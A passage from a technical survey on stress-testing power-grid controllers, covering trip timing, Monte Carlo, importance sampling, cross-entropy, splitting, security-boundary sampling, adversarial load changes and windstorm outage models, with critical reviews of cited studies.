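where N is the number of lines newly lost and L is the demand still supplied. Losing one line costs 0.995. Cutting off every remaining customer costs 1, about the same. Someone who cares about blackouts would want a much heavier penalty on lost demand, and should judge the controller by the demand it saves.

The dangerous outage sets from the Polish model could serve as harder starting points for a controller like this. Running Random Chemistry with the controller inside the simulator would be better still, but the search might become less efficient, because an extra outage could make the controller act sooner and turn a failure into a success.

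### How much time the controller has

The simulator that Zhou, He and colleagues used does not track how much time passes within a cascade, so the controller can act in every round, however quickly the lines would have tripped in reality. They justify this with historical data in which 10 to 20 minutes typically pass between successive generations of outages, where a generation is a group of outages that occur almost simultaneously.

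*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) describes the usual way to group outage records, in which outages less than a minute apart belong to the same generation and a gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade. If the 10 to 20 minutes come from records grouped this way, they measure the pauses between generations rather than the time between individual trips, and no pause can be shorter than about a minute. Any trips within a generation are over before the controller's first opportunity to act. Most of the 6,687 cascades in the 2018 analysis had only one generation, so they had no such pause.

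Song and colleagues disconnected two lines in a simulated 39-bus grid, and nothing else tripped for almost 52 seconds. Then six more lines tripped within one second, and the grid broke into three islands, one of which blacked out. A controller that acts every five minutes, as in Grid2Op, would have had no chance to act. One that responds within a few seconds could have used the quiet period if it detected the danger and could act without human approval. Once the second of the six lines had tripped, even a fast controller would probably have been too late.

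The same controller can pass or fail depending on how long overloaded lines take to trip. In the earlier example with three parallel lines, one outage leaves the other two at 125% of their limits, and a gas plant needs seven and a half minutes to relieve them. The controller passes if lines trip after ten minutes. Under the rule from the Polish study, they trip after ten seconds, when the plant has supplied just over 1 MW of the 60 MW needed, and the city blacks out. Automatic load shedding could still act in time, but generator redispatch or any action that waits three minutes for an operator's approval could not. A tester who doesn't know the real protection settings should run each dangerous set of outages with both fast and slow trip times and report the shortest trip delay at which the controller still prevents the blackout.

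## Estimating the probability of rare overloads with importance sampling and splitting

Crude Monte Carlo can estimate how often a controller will black out the grid, but it needs a very large number of runs when blackouts are rare. Importance sampling and splitting can need far fewer runs if they sample every important way the grid can fail.

### How many runs crude Monte Carlo needs

Let p be the probability that a random scenario ends in failure. Score each run 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the average over n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

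$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

If p is one in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million runs. These would contain about 100 failures on average. For any small p, an error of 10% takes about 100 failures and an error of 1% takes about 10,000. If each run covers a week in five-minute steps and a power flow takes 10 milliseconds, 100 million runs would take one processor 64 years.

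Crude Monte Carlo is good enough for a controller that fails often. The Amsterdam controller failed 58 of its 764 practice runs, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 8% with a relative error of about 13%.

### Importance sampling with three lines

Write π(x) for the nominal probability of scenario x, and let I(x) be 1 if the controller fails in x and 0 otherwise. The tester can choose any other distribution q and rewrite the failure probability as an average over q:

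$$p = \sum_x I(x)\,\pi(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

This leads to the importance-sampling estimator. The tester draws n scenarios from q, multiplies each failure by a weight w, and takes the average:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every scenario in which the controller can fail. Its variance is

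$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x I(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)^2}{q(x)} - p^2\right)$$

which is zero when

$$q^*(x) = \frac{I(x)\,\pi(x)}{p}$$

Under this ideal distribution, every run is a failure with weight p, so one run would be enough. Using it is impractical because it requires knowing p and every failure in advance, but testers can aim to draw only failures, and likely ones more often than unlikely ones. A sampler that always picks the most severe scenario would be a poor choice, since severe scenarios may contribute little to the total probability of failure.

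Take the earlier example of three independent lines, each out one hour in a thousand, and a controller that fails when two or more are out. The exact failure probability is 2.998 × 10⁻⁶, and crude Monte Carlo needs about 33 million runs to estimate it within 10%. Now suppose the tester tosses a fair coin for each line instead. Each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8 under q, and the weights are as follows:

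| Lines out | Chance under q | Weight of each run | Does the controller fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 7.98 | No |
| One | 3/8 | 0.00798 | No |
| Two | 3/8 | 0.000007992 | Yes |
| Three | 1/8 | 0.000000008 | Yes |

If 1,000 runs include 375 double outages and 125 triple outages, the estimate is (375 × 7.992 × 10⁻⁶ + 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹)/1,000, which is 2.998 × 10⁻⁶. The variance formula gives a relative error of 1.29/√n, so about 170 runs are enough for a 10% relative error, which took 33 million runs before. With three lines, a tester would add up the probabilities by hand, but the same weighting method works when there are too many combinations to list.

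### Finding a sampling distribution by cross-entropy

With hundreds of lines, choosing q by hand is hard. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions that has adjustable settings and improves the settings in rounds. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, use it for scenarios that consist of a short circuit on one line and the time the fault lasts. With their settings, the procedure is:

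1. Draw 200 scenarios from the current q, simulate them, and sort them by severity.
2. Keep the worst 20.
3. Refit q to those 20, giving each scenario its weight π/q so that likely scenarios count for more. The new probability of a fault on a given line is that line's share of the total weight, and the new average duration is the weighted average of the 20 durations.
4. Blend the new settings with the old ones, so that one unlucky round doesn't remove a line from consideration.
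5. Repeat for 15 rounds, then fix q and draw a fresh batch of scenarios for the estimate.

The third step chooses the settings ν that maximise

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }20} w(x_i)\,\log q_\nu(x_i)$$

With enough samples, this brings q as close as its family allows to the ideal distribution for the current level of severity. The rounds are necessary because the first 200 scenarios may contain no failures, but the worst 20 are closer to failure than the others, and sampling around them produces scenarios that are closer still.

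### Overloads in the seconds after a fault

A line can exceed its limit during the power swings that follow a short circuit, even if its flow is acceptable before and afterwards, so a steady-state N-1 check would miss the overload. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues first studied these overloads on a 32-bus model of the Israeli grid in *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025). The 2026 study used the 118-bus grid.

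In the later study, each fault strikes one of 177 lines with equal probability. It reduces the line's ability to carry power to two thirds of normal for a random time that averages 0.1 seconds, and then the line recovers. The model follows the generators' swings with linear equations and adds random noise near the fault. Severity is the total time that the monitored lines spend above their limits:

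$$S = \sum_l \int_0^T \mathbf{1}\left(|f_l(t)| > f_l^{\max}\right)dt$$

Two lines that are overloaded for three seconds each therefore give a severity of six seconds.

Almada and colleagues reported "orders-of-magnitude computational speedup relative to brute-force Monte Carlo" in the abstract of the first version, and a saving of one to two orders of magnitude in samples in the text. Their benchmark shows a much smaller saving. According to the revised version, the listed sample sizes also leave out the 3,000 runs (15 rounds of 200) that the method uses to adapt q. The table adds those runs and uses the earlier formula to calculate the error of one crude Monte Carlo batch.

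| Overload lasts longer than | Probability | Cross-entropy runs listed | With adaptation | Crude Monte Carlo runs | Saving with adaptation | Calculated crude error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.243 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 times | 1.8% |
| 0.5 s | 0.131 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 25,000 | 3.8 times | 1.6% |
| 5 s | 0.0131 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 50,000 | 3.8 times | 3.9% |
| 10 s | 0.00212 | 12,500 | 15,500 | 50,000 | 3.2 times | 9.7% |

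Even these modest savings are uncertain, because the study doesn't give the error of the cross-entropy estimates. Using a third as many runs saves nothing if the result is much less precise. In the revised version, Almada and colleagues say the benchmark does not establish equal precision, a convergence rate or a controlled speedup. They also drop the conclusion that the method is ready for real-time use. At the listed speeds, a run takes about a tenth of a second, so 100,000 runs take more than two and a half hours. The first version gave a time of under a second for that many fault simulations.

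Almada and colleagues also list crude Monte Carlo probabilities of 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.89 × 10⁻⁶ for batches of 50,000 runs without noise. The smallest nonzero result a batch of that size can give is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so neither figure can come from a single batch, as they acknowledge in the revision. The results with noise seem to have the same problem. For example, the first version gives 0.24257514 for a batch of 10,000, which can only produce multiples of 0.0001. The two methods also agree to within 0.1% in every row of the table, far more closely than would normally be expected from the calculated errors. Averaging over many batches could explain all of this, but then crude Monte Carlo used more runs than the table lists.

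In the Israeli study, too, the sampling results fall short of the main claim. Almada and colleagues claim a thousandfold gain in efficiency over direct Monte Carlo, but cross-entropy reduced the number of runs only five- to tenfold, and the rest of the gain would have to come from solving the equations faster. The rarest event they estimated had a probability of about 0.0004. Crude Monte Carlo would have produced about 20 such events in its 50,000 runs, for an error of about 22%.

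The choice of model affects the estimates much more than any of these sampling errors. On the 118-bus grid, adding the noise raised the probability of more than ten seconds of overload from about two in a million to about two in a thousand. Nobody has calibrated the amount of noise against measurements or a more detailed simulation. The model also omits voltage changes and protection, and a few seconds of overload wouldn't necessarily damage a line. Almada and colleagues now present the method as a way to choose faults for detailed simulation, which the evidence supports better than the original claim.

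### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting doesn't require the tester to design a sampling distribution. It divides the path to failure into levels of increasing severity and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing from each level to the next:

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Suppose failure means losing more than 40% of demand. The tester simulates 1,000 random scenarios, and 100 of them lose more than 2%, so 2% becomes the first level. Small random changes to those 100 produce 1,000 scenarios that all lose more than 2%, and 100 of these lose more than 5%. The tester repeats the process with levels of 9%, 15%, 24% and 40%, and each time a tenth of the scenarios exceed the new level. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs.

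If the scenarios at each level were independent, the relative error with N runs per level would be approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}} = \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.9}{0.1\,N}}$$

where each p_k is 0.1. That is 23% for N = 1,000. Reducing it to 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for crude Monte Carlo. The real error is usually larger, because scenarios made by altering the same survivor resemble one another.

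This version, in which the tester alters complete scenarios, is called subset simulation. RESTART, short for Repetitive Simulation Trials After Reaching Thresholds, applies splitting to a simulation that unfolds over time. Whenever a run crosses a threshold, the software saves the state of the grid and starts several copies from there, each with different random events from then on. It stops a copy if the grid recovers and drops back below the threshold. The tester gives the copies less weight so that the extra runs don't inflate the estimated probability.

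Both versions depend on a good measure of severity. Futalef, Di Maio and Zio, in *A Dynamic Importance Function for Accidental Scenarios Generation by RESTART*, compared four measures on the 14-bus grid, giving each six hours of computing. Their own measure adds up the loading of each component, with more weight for those central to the network. With RESTART guided by this measure, 89% of the simulated states exceeded the measure's second threshold, compared with 20% under crude Monte Carlo. But almost half of the crude Monte Carlo states exceeded the first threshold, so neither level is rare. No method produced a state in which customers lost more than 4% of their demand on average. The comparison therefore shows that RESTART can reach more heavily stressed states, but is poor evidence that RESTART finds blackouts.

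One of the other measures was unserved energy, which stays at zero until customers lose supply. It gave RESTART no sign of an approaching failure, so the method behaved like crude Monte Carlo. The same could happen if a tester measured severity only by lost demand and the learned controller prevented every overload until it suddenly lost control. Line loadings or the number of components out would give an earlier warning. Futalef and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues used the number of lines out in a 2013 study that applied splitting to cascading blackouts. That measure is a natural choice for cascades because lines fail one after another, but it treats important and minor lines alike, which is why Futalef and colleagues preferred a measure based on loading and position.

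### Failure regions that the samples miss

The three-line example can show how badly importance sampling fails when the tester overlooks a weakness. Suppose the controller also fails whenever a certain transformer is out, which has a probability of one in 100,000. The true failure probability is now about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know about this weakness, so the sampling distribution still gives each line a one-half probability of being out but leaves the transformer at its normal outage rate.

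A campaign of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no transformer outage. If it contains none, the tester gets an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 4%, although the true value is more than four times as high. The small error is misleading because the tester calculates it only from the failures in the sample.

The estimator is still unbiased, so its average over a huge number of campaigns would be correct, but almost every campaign gives an estimate that is too low. In about one campaign in 800, a transformer outage appears in a run where all three lines are in service. That run has a weight of almost 8, which raises the estimate to 0.008, about 600 times too high.

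A common check is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. In the example, it is about 375 for the failing runs, which looks adequate. A low value can show that an estimate depends on a handful of runs, but a high value doesn't rule out a missing region, because scenarios that nobody drew have no weights in the formula.

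Effective sample size is better at showing why importance sampling gets harder on larger grids. Each component with a nominal outage probability π and a sampling probability q multiplies the average squared weight by

$$1 + \frac{(q-\pi)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

If the tester raises each line's outage probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, each line divides the effective sample size by only about 1.008. These factors multiply, so 186 lines reduce the effective sample size to 22% of the number of runs. The 2,896 lines and transformers in the Polish model reduce it to about one 18-billionth of the number of runs.

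Cross-entropy tries to raise the probabilities of only the components that matter, but 20 scenarios per round are far too few to fit thousands of probabilities. *Simulating rare interruption events in reliability of supply analysis*, a summary from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a version of cross-entropy with importance resampling, which redraws from existing scenarios according to their weights. On test systems, this method estimated the average energy not supplied much faster than ordinary Monte Carlo, but it had difficulty with large systems with many components, possibly for the same reason. SINTEF recommends it for small systems or for sections of a large one. A second method, which simulates conditional on a rare event having occurred, scaled better.

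Splitting can miss failures too. *Outperforming Subset Simulation by Skipping* (Wang, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of losing more than 57.8% of demand on the 14-bus grid, about one in 100,000 under the paper's assumed damage rates. In 100 million crude Monte Carlo runs, they found more than 40 distinct combinations of damaged components that caused such a loss, some of which had little in common with any of the others. Subset simulation makes small changes to the scenarios it keeps at each level, so it may never get from one kind of failure to another if the scenarios in between are not severe enough to keep.

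Wang and colleagues let the algorithm try again when a proposed change fails, up to a fixed number of times, before it repeats the current scenario. They ran the versions with and without retries 200 times each, with the same average budget of 7,000 simulations. The version with retries found more of the distinct failures and gave better estimates. In an easier case, with a failure probability of 1.1 in 10,000, it found only slightly more. The comparison is fair because the budget includes the simulations used for retries, but it covers only one small grid, and a method that finds more failures may still miss some.

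About 93% of crude Monte Carlo campaigns with 7,000 runs would have produced no failures, and the tester could see that there was nothing to estimate from. Importance sampling and splitting, however, can produce an estimate that looks precise even when it is based on an incomplete set of failures.

Repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds helps if each repetition could find a different region, because the estimates will then differ by much more than their stated errors. But the estimates will agree if every repetition misses the same region. In the transformer example, ten campaigns of 1,000 runs with the same sampling distribution have about a 90% chance of never drawing the transformer outage. Repeating a cross-entropy study should therefore include the rounds that adapt q, because new batches drawn from the old q would undersample the same regions.

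A stronger check is to look for failures by another method and calculate the weight each one would have had. In the example, a simple N-1 check would find the transformer, and its weight of almost 8 would stand out against the typical 8 × 10⁻⁶. The tester could then raise the transformer's outage probability and run the study again. On a larger grid, Random Chemistry or an adversary could supply the failures to check. This doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, but it's an easy way to find some of the gaps.

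### Using weaker agents to test a trained one

Researchers outside the power industry have used these methods to test learned agents directly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two agents at DeepMind, one that drove a simulated car and one that kept a simulated human body standing. After training for 300,000 episodes, the second agent typically fell once in 110,000. Fitting a model to predict its falls would have taken many more episodes than training the agent.

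They solved this by training a neural network on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The network predicted the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

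| Agent | Episodes to find a failure by random testing | With the failure predictor | Typical speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents for each task. Another simple approach for the standing agent, restarting from conditions that had caused a fall in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes.

Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor for importance sampling to estimate the failure probability. Because the agent and its environment behave partly at random, the same starting conditions can lead to success or failure. The ideal sampling distribution is therefore proportional to the nominal probability times the square root of the true failure probability. In practice, the tester draws starting conditions x from the nominal distribution and uses the predictor to estimate their failure probability,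 f(x). The tester then runs the agent with probability √f(x) and otherwise discards x. If the predictor gives one start a 1% chance of failure and another a 0.01% chance, the tester runs them with probabilities of 10% and 1%. The tester weights each failure in inverse proportion to the probability of running that start. The predictor takes hardly any computing time, even when the tester discards thousands of starts.

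Uesato and colleagues report that this made a reliable estimate practical for the standing agent, where it had previously required more computation than training. An error in the predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as f stays above zero, but it can greatly increase the variance. If the final agent has a weakness that its earlier versions lacked, the predictor may assign a failure probability close to zero to the conditions that expose it, and the tester will almost never run them, as in the transformer example.

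In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues proposed neural bridge sampling, a related method for testing autonomous systems. Like splitting, it moves a set of scenarios from the nominal distribution towards failure through a series of intermediate distributions. It estimates the failure probability from the ratios between neighbouring distributions. A neural network makes neighbouring distributions overlap more, so the ratios are less noisy.

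The grid studies above that use importance sampling or splitting do not test a learned controller. The closest is the RESTART study, in which a conventional optimiser reset the generators every 15 minutes, so the simulation included a controller's response to each outage. A learned policy could replace the optimiser without changing the method. Copies of the policy saved earlier in training could supply the failures needed to fit a predictor like Uesato's. The predictor would take the operating point and the outages as inputs, and the tester would have to check that the final policy does not fail in ways the earlier copies did not.

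If the policy and simulator are deterministic and the tester has drawn all the outages before the run, every copy that splitting starts from a saved state will follow the same path. To use splitting with a grid controller, the tester has to redraw the outages that come after the split and save any internal memory the controller has along with the state of the grid.

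## Sampling operating points near the security boundary

The same outage can be harmless at one operating point and severe at another. In the example with three identical lines, losing one is safe while the city draws 200 MW but overloads the other two at 300 MW. The result changes at 240 MW, which is the security boundary for this outage. In a grid with many generators and loads, the boundary is a surface separating the operating points that withstand a given set of contingencies from those that don't. Points close to this surface are the most informative, because testers who know where it lies can classify points far from it without simulating them.

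### Why ordinary data miss the boundary

Historical records contain few such points because operators avoid them. An operator who follows the N-1 standard would start the gas plant before the flow into the city exceeded 240 MW, so the records would show almost nothing beyond the boundary.

Uniform sampling has the opposite problem, since most combinations of generator outputs are insecure. Suppose each of n generators can run anywhere between zero and full output, and the grid is secure only when every generator is in the middle half of its range. Count a point as near the boundary if it lies outside a central box that spans 45% of each range but inside one that spans 55%. The share of uniform samples near the boundary is then

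$$0.55^n - 0.45^n$$

| Generators | Secure share | Share near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.22% |
| 20 | 0.000095% | 0.00063% |

With 20 generators, only about one sample in 160,000 is informative. The share of informative samples falls sharply as generators are added because many limits have to hold at once. If a single flat limit cut the space in half, the share of samples within a fixed distance of it would hardly change with the number of generators.

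### Walking towards the boundary

Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, developed a method that discards impossible regions and then moves from sampled points towards the boundary. They call a point secure if the grid withstands the loss of any one line on their list and its damping ratio stays at or above 3%. The damping ratio measures how quickly generators stop swinging against one another after a small disturbance. Each swing has an eigenvalue σ + jω in the linearised equations of the grid, and its damping ratio is

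$$\zeta = \frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}}$$

The least damped swing determines the result. At 3%, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before, and at zero the swings never die away. Thams and colleagues count points between 2.75% and 3.25% as near the boundary. Their procedure is:

1. Spread sample points evenly over the possible generator outputs and test each against a relaxed version of the AC constraints. The relaxed version permits everything the true constraints permit and more, but it is easier to solve. If a point fails, find its distance R to the nearest point that passes. No feasible point can be closer than R, so discard everything within that distance.
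2. Repeat this with the five most critical line outages included.
3. From each surviving point, adjust the generators in the direction that brings the damping ratio towards 3% fastest, using large steps far from the boundary and small steps near it.
4. On reaching the 2.75–3.25% band, test the neighbouring points too, and continue by changing one generator at a time.
5. Check every point that looks secure, or nearly so, against all the listed outages.

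The third step is a form of steepest descent:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k \nabla d(x_k), \qquad d(x) = |\zeta(x) - 3\%|$$

where x is the set of generator outputs and α the step size. To save time, each walk considers only the outage that a quick ranking picks as most critical. On a 14-bus grid, the ranking was right in about 95% of cases, and the final check is there to catch the errors.

| Grid | Method | Time | Points found near the boundary |
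|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Testing every combination | 556 minutes | 1,457 |
| 14 buses | Importance sampling | 37 minutes | 1,457 |
| 14 buses | Directed walks | 3.8 minutes | 1,457 |
| 162 buses | Importance sampling | 35.7 hours | 901 |
| 162 buses | Directed walks | 37.1 hours | 183,295 |

The 14-bus grid has 2.5 million combinations in steps of 1 MW for one pattern of demand, and the 1,457 points are 0.06% of them. Thams and colleagues did not time uniform random sampling, but even without repeats it would take about half as long as the exhaustive search to find half the points. On the 162-bus grid, an exhaustive search would have to cover about 7.6 × 10²⁹ combinations.

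The 200-fold advantage on the larger grid overstates the gain in information, because the method deliberately collects neighbouring points that may differ by only 1 MW. Thams and colleagues also left out a few lines whose loss would leave the grid unsafe however generation was adjusted. Those outages have no boundary to find, so a tester would have to study them separately.

### Whether boundary points make better training data

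*A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) combines directed walks with a faster way of discarding infeasible regions, using flat planes instead of spheres to cut them off. In the resulting datasets, 85% of the points on a 39-bus grid and 79% on a 162-bus grid lay near the boundary, compared with 2.8% and 3.5% of evenly spread samples. These percentages cover only the finished datasets, not all the simulations needed to make them, and the paper gives no computing times. It also leaves out contingencies, so its boundary concerns only operating limits and damping in the intact grid.

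They then trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to predict whether a point is secure. The table gives the trees' F1 scores for the 162-bus grid. A score of 1 means no errors.

| Training data | Score on evenly spread points | Score very close to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.99 | 0.72 |

All three classifiers look excellent on evenly spread points, so testing only on those points would miss the large differences near the boundary. The walk-trained classifier had some advantage in the last column because the same method generated the test points. Its dataset also failed to cover the whole boundary in some plots. Giraud and colleagues recommend including points farther from the boundary, and found that an equal mix of secure and insecure points improved the results considerably.

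### Letting a classifier choose the next simulation

A directed walk needs a numerical measure of stability that changes smoothly with the generator outputs, whereas a method guided by a classifier needs only pass-or-fail results. The tester simulates a first batch of cases, trains a classifier on the results, and then simulates the cases about which the classifier is least certain, which tend to lie near the boundary. The tester then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

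Leskovec, Mylonas and Kenda (2025) propose this for N-1 checks, using three measures of uncertainty (entropy, margin and uncertainty sampling). With only two classes, the standard forms of these measures rank cases identically, because each ranks them by how close the predicted probability is to 50%. The choice of measure therefore probably matters much less than the choice of first batch.

If that batch misses an insecure region, the classifier may never select points there for simulation. Sabot and colleagues see the same weakness in adaptive importance sampling. In their 73-bus study, the possible error from missed regions was larger than the ordinary sampling error for most contingencies, so they drew operating points from the nominal distribution instead. Directed walks depend less on a first batch of failures, but they can also miss part of the boundary if no walk starts near it. Reserving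 part of every batch for random points would limit the problem for both the classifier and directed walks.

### Datasets built from optimal power flow

Many public datasets come from optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. Researchers usually vary each load by 10–20% around its normal value and repeat the calculation for each variation. *OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) instead samples loads across the whole range that the grid might be able to serve, removing regions that are provably infeasible.

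They measured variety by counting the different combinations of limits that were binding, such as a line at full capacity or a generator at its maximum. Among 10,000 solutions for the 57-bus grid, their method found 9,958 combinations, while varying loads by 20% found 33. On the 118-bus grid, the counts were 9,980 and 2,731. Almost every new sample from their method still produced a new combination, so even their dataset covers only a small part of the possible combinations. Some of that variety may also be unrealistic, because the method lets individual loads fall to zero.

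These datasets are less useful for stress tests than their variety suggests. OPF-Learn keeps only feasible points, so it has no examples from beyond the boundary, and it does not require them to withstand an outage. *OPFData* (Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues, 2024) is much larger and includes altered grid topologies. But each solution is optimised for the altered grid, whereas in a real outage the generators were set for the intact grid. Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac (2023) also aim for diversity in *Split-based sequential sampling for realtime security assessment*, and measure it by the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points. A few extreme points can make that shape large, so a large volume is weak evidence that a dataset covers the security boundary inside it. Datasets from grid operators would be more realistic, but privacy and security rules keep them from the public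 (*PGLearn*, 2025).

### The smallest load change that makes dispatch infeasible

Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, search for the nearest point at which no generator settings can serve the load. In the DC approximation, the limits form a set of linear inequalities:

$$Ap + B\delta + c \le 0$$

where p is the generator outputs and δ the change in each load. They look for the δ with the smallest sum of squares that leaves no valid p.

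A result called Farkas' lemma gives a test for this. The inequalities have no solution exactly when someone can multiply them by non-negative weights μ and add them up to get a contradiction:

$$A^T\mu = 0, \qquad \mu^T(B\delta + c) > 0$$

For example, suppose the three lines can bring at most 360 MW into the city and the gas plant can produce at most 100 MW. If the city draws D MW and the plant produces g MW, then D − g ≤ 360 and g ≤ 100. Adding the two inequalities gives D ≤ 460. At a starting demand of 300 MW, any increase above 160 MW therefore makes dispatch infeasible.

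With many loads, the problem is hard because μ and δ multiply each other. An ordinary solver can find a harmful load change but cannot prove that no smaller one exists. To get that proof, Chevalier and Wheeler look for a rule that adjusts generators in proportion to the load changes. If the rule keeps the grid within its limits for every change up to a certain size, no change within that size can make dispatch infeasible.

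On six of the seven test grids, which had 5 to 60 buses, the guaranteed lower bound on the size of a harmful change was within 1% of the smallest harmful change found, and the computation took under a second. On the 118-bus grid, the squared sizes were 0.409 for the bound and 0.580 for the smallest change found. Taking square roots, the guaranteed distance is 16% shorter, and the true minimum lies between the two. On the 57-bus grid, the smallest harmful change slightly increased some loads and slightly decreased others, so a tester who only scaled up total demand would not have found it.

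Past this limit, even a perfect controller that can only change generation has to shed load, but a real one may fail much earlier. The method ignores voltages and how fast generators can change their output. The published tests included no outages, although Chevalier and Wheeler say the method could accommodate them. The smallest change is also not necessarily the most likely, so Chevalier and Wheeler suggest weighting each load by how much it normally varies, which would make the result more relevant to everyday risk.

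### Generating grids that satisfy the AC equations

Random combinations of loads and network data often have no AC power flow solution, which wastes simulations. In *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to produce workable combinations. The models generate a network, then the electrical properties of its lines, then a series of loads. Training rewards the generator when the AC power flow has a solution, and rewards it more when limit violations are small.

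They trained on 2,000 randomly altered versions of each test grid. For the 118-bus grid, 92.8% of the generated cases had an AC solution, compared with 78.6% of randomly altered cases. After single-line outages, these figures fell to 68.5% and 41.3%. Having a solution is a much weaker condition than N-1 security, because lines could still be overloaded.

Because the model changes the network itself, it is better suited to testing whether a controller copes with unfamiliar grids than to testing it on one particular grid. The reward also favours cases with comfortable margins. Stress testing needs cases that are physically possible but close to failure, so the reward would probably need to favour small margins instead of small violations.

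### What a boundary-heavy database costs

Testing a controller on a database made up mostly of points near the security boundary overstates how often it fails in real operation. Suppose 1% of real operating points lie near the boundary, and the controller fails at 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its true failure rate is about 0.3%. In a database with 85% of its points near the boundary, it would fail at about 17% of them overall.

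Importance weights could correct this if the tester knew how likely the method was to pick each point, but a directed walk doesn't provide that probability. The tester could weight the two groups by their real shares, 1% and 99%, after estimating those shares from a nominal sample. Even then, the walks may oversample parts of the boundary where the grid rarely operates. It is safer to use boundary points to find weaknesses and a separate nominal sample to estimate the failure rate.

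The boundary may also be the wrong one for a learned controller, because Thams and colleagues keep the generator settings fixed after an outage, as conventional N-1 studies do, whereas the controller would change them. In the three-line example, the gas plant can provide 80 MW of relief before the overloaded lines trip, which raises the boundary from 240 MW to 320 MW. If the controller must wait three minutes for an operator's approval, the boundary is 296 MW. A database concentrated around 240 MW would test this controller where it passes easily and miss the region where it starts to fail. A bad controller could also lower the boundary by taking a harmful action at a point that was safe without it.

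The tester therefore has to run the controller inside the simulation while searching for the boundary. Directed walks may work poorly because a controller that switches lines can change its action abruptly after a tiny change in load, which makes the slope unreliable. It is simpler to start with one point where the controller passes and one where it fails, test the midpoint, and repeat on the half that still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. Ten runs narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original width. Retraining the controller can move the boundary again, so the tester has to repeat the search for each new version.

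## Storms, ice and wildfire turned into line outages

A storm can take out lines that share no equipment, because the same wind hits them all. To generate such outages, testers simulate the weather and work out which components it breaks. Panteli, Mancarella and colleagues did this for windstorms on a reduced model of Britain's transmission grid in *Power System Resilience to Extreme Weather* (2017).

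### From a windstorm to lost supply

They moved a simulated storm across the network, one time step after another. In outline, each step works like this:

1. Set the wind speed in each region for that moment.
2. Read each component's failure probability off its fragility curve, which relates wind speed to the chance of failure.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, which fails if the number is below that probability.
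4. Give each failed component a repair time and keep it out of service until then.
5. Solve an optimal power flow for the remaining grid to find how much demand the operator has to cut.

Many repetitions give a distribution of lost supply. Panteli and colleagues report both infrastructure measures, such as how much of the network is still standing, and operational ones, such as how much demand it serves. They also rank components by how much the grid would gain if each one withstood the storm, and find that the critical parts of the network change with the storm's intensity. A list of weak points based on a moderate storm may therefore be wrong for a severe one.

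To test a learned controller, the tester would let it act in place of the optimiser in the fifth step. The test grid also needs geographic locations, which the 118-bus grid lacks. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) therefore lays that grid over Wyoming, then estimates line failure probabilities from random wind speeds and follows the resulting cascades.

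### One tower, then a line of 100

Fragility curves usually have a lognormal form:

$$P(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(w/w_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here w is the gust speed, w₀ is the speed at which half of such towers would fail, β measures how much their strength varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If w₀ is 60 metres per second and β is 0.2, then in a gust of 35 metres per second the fraction is −2.695 and the failure probability is 0.35%.

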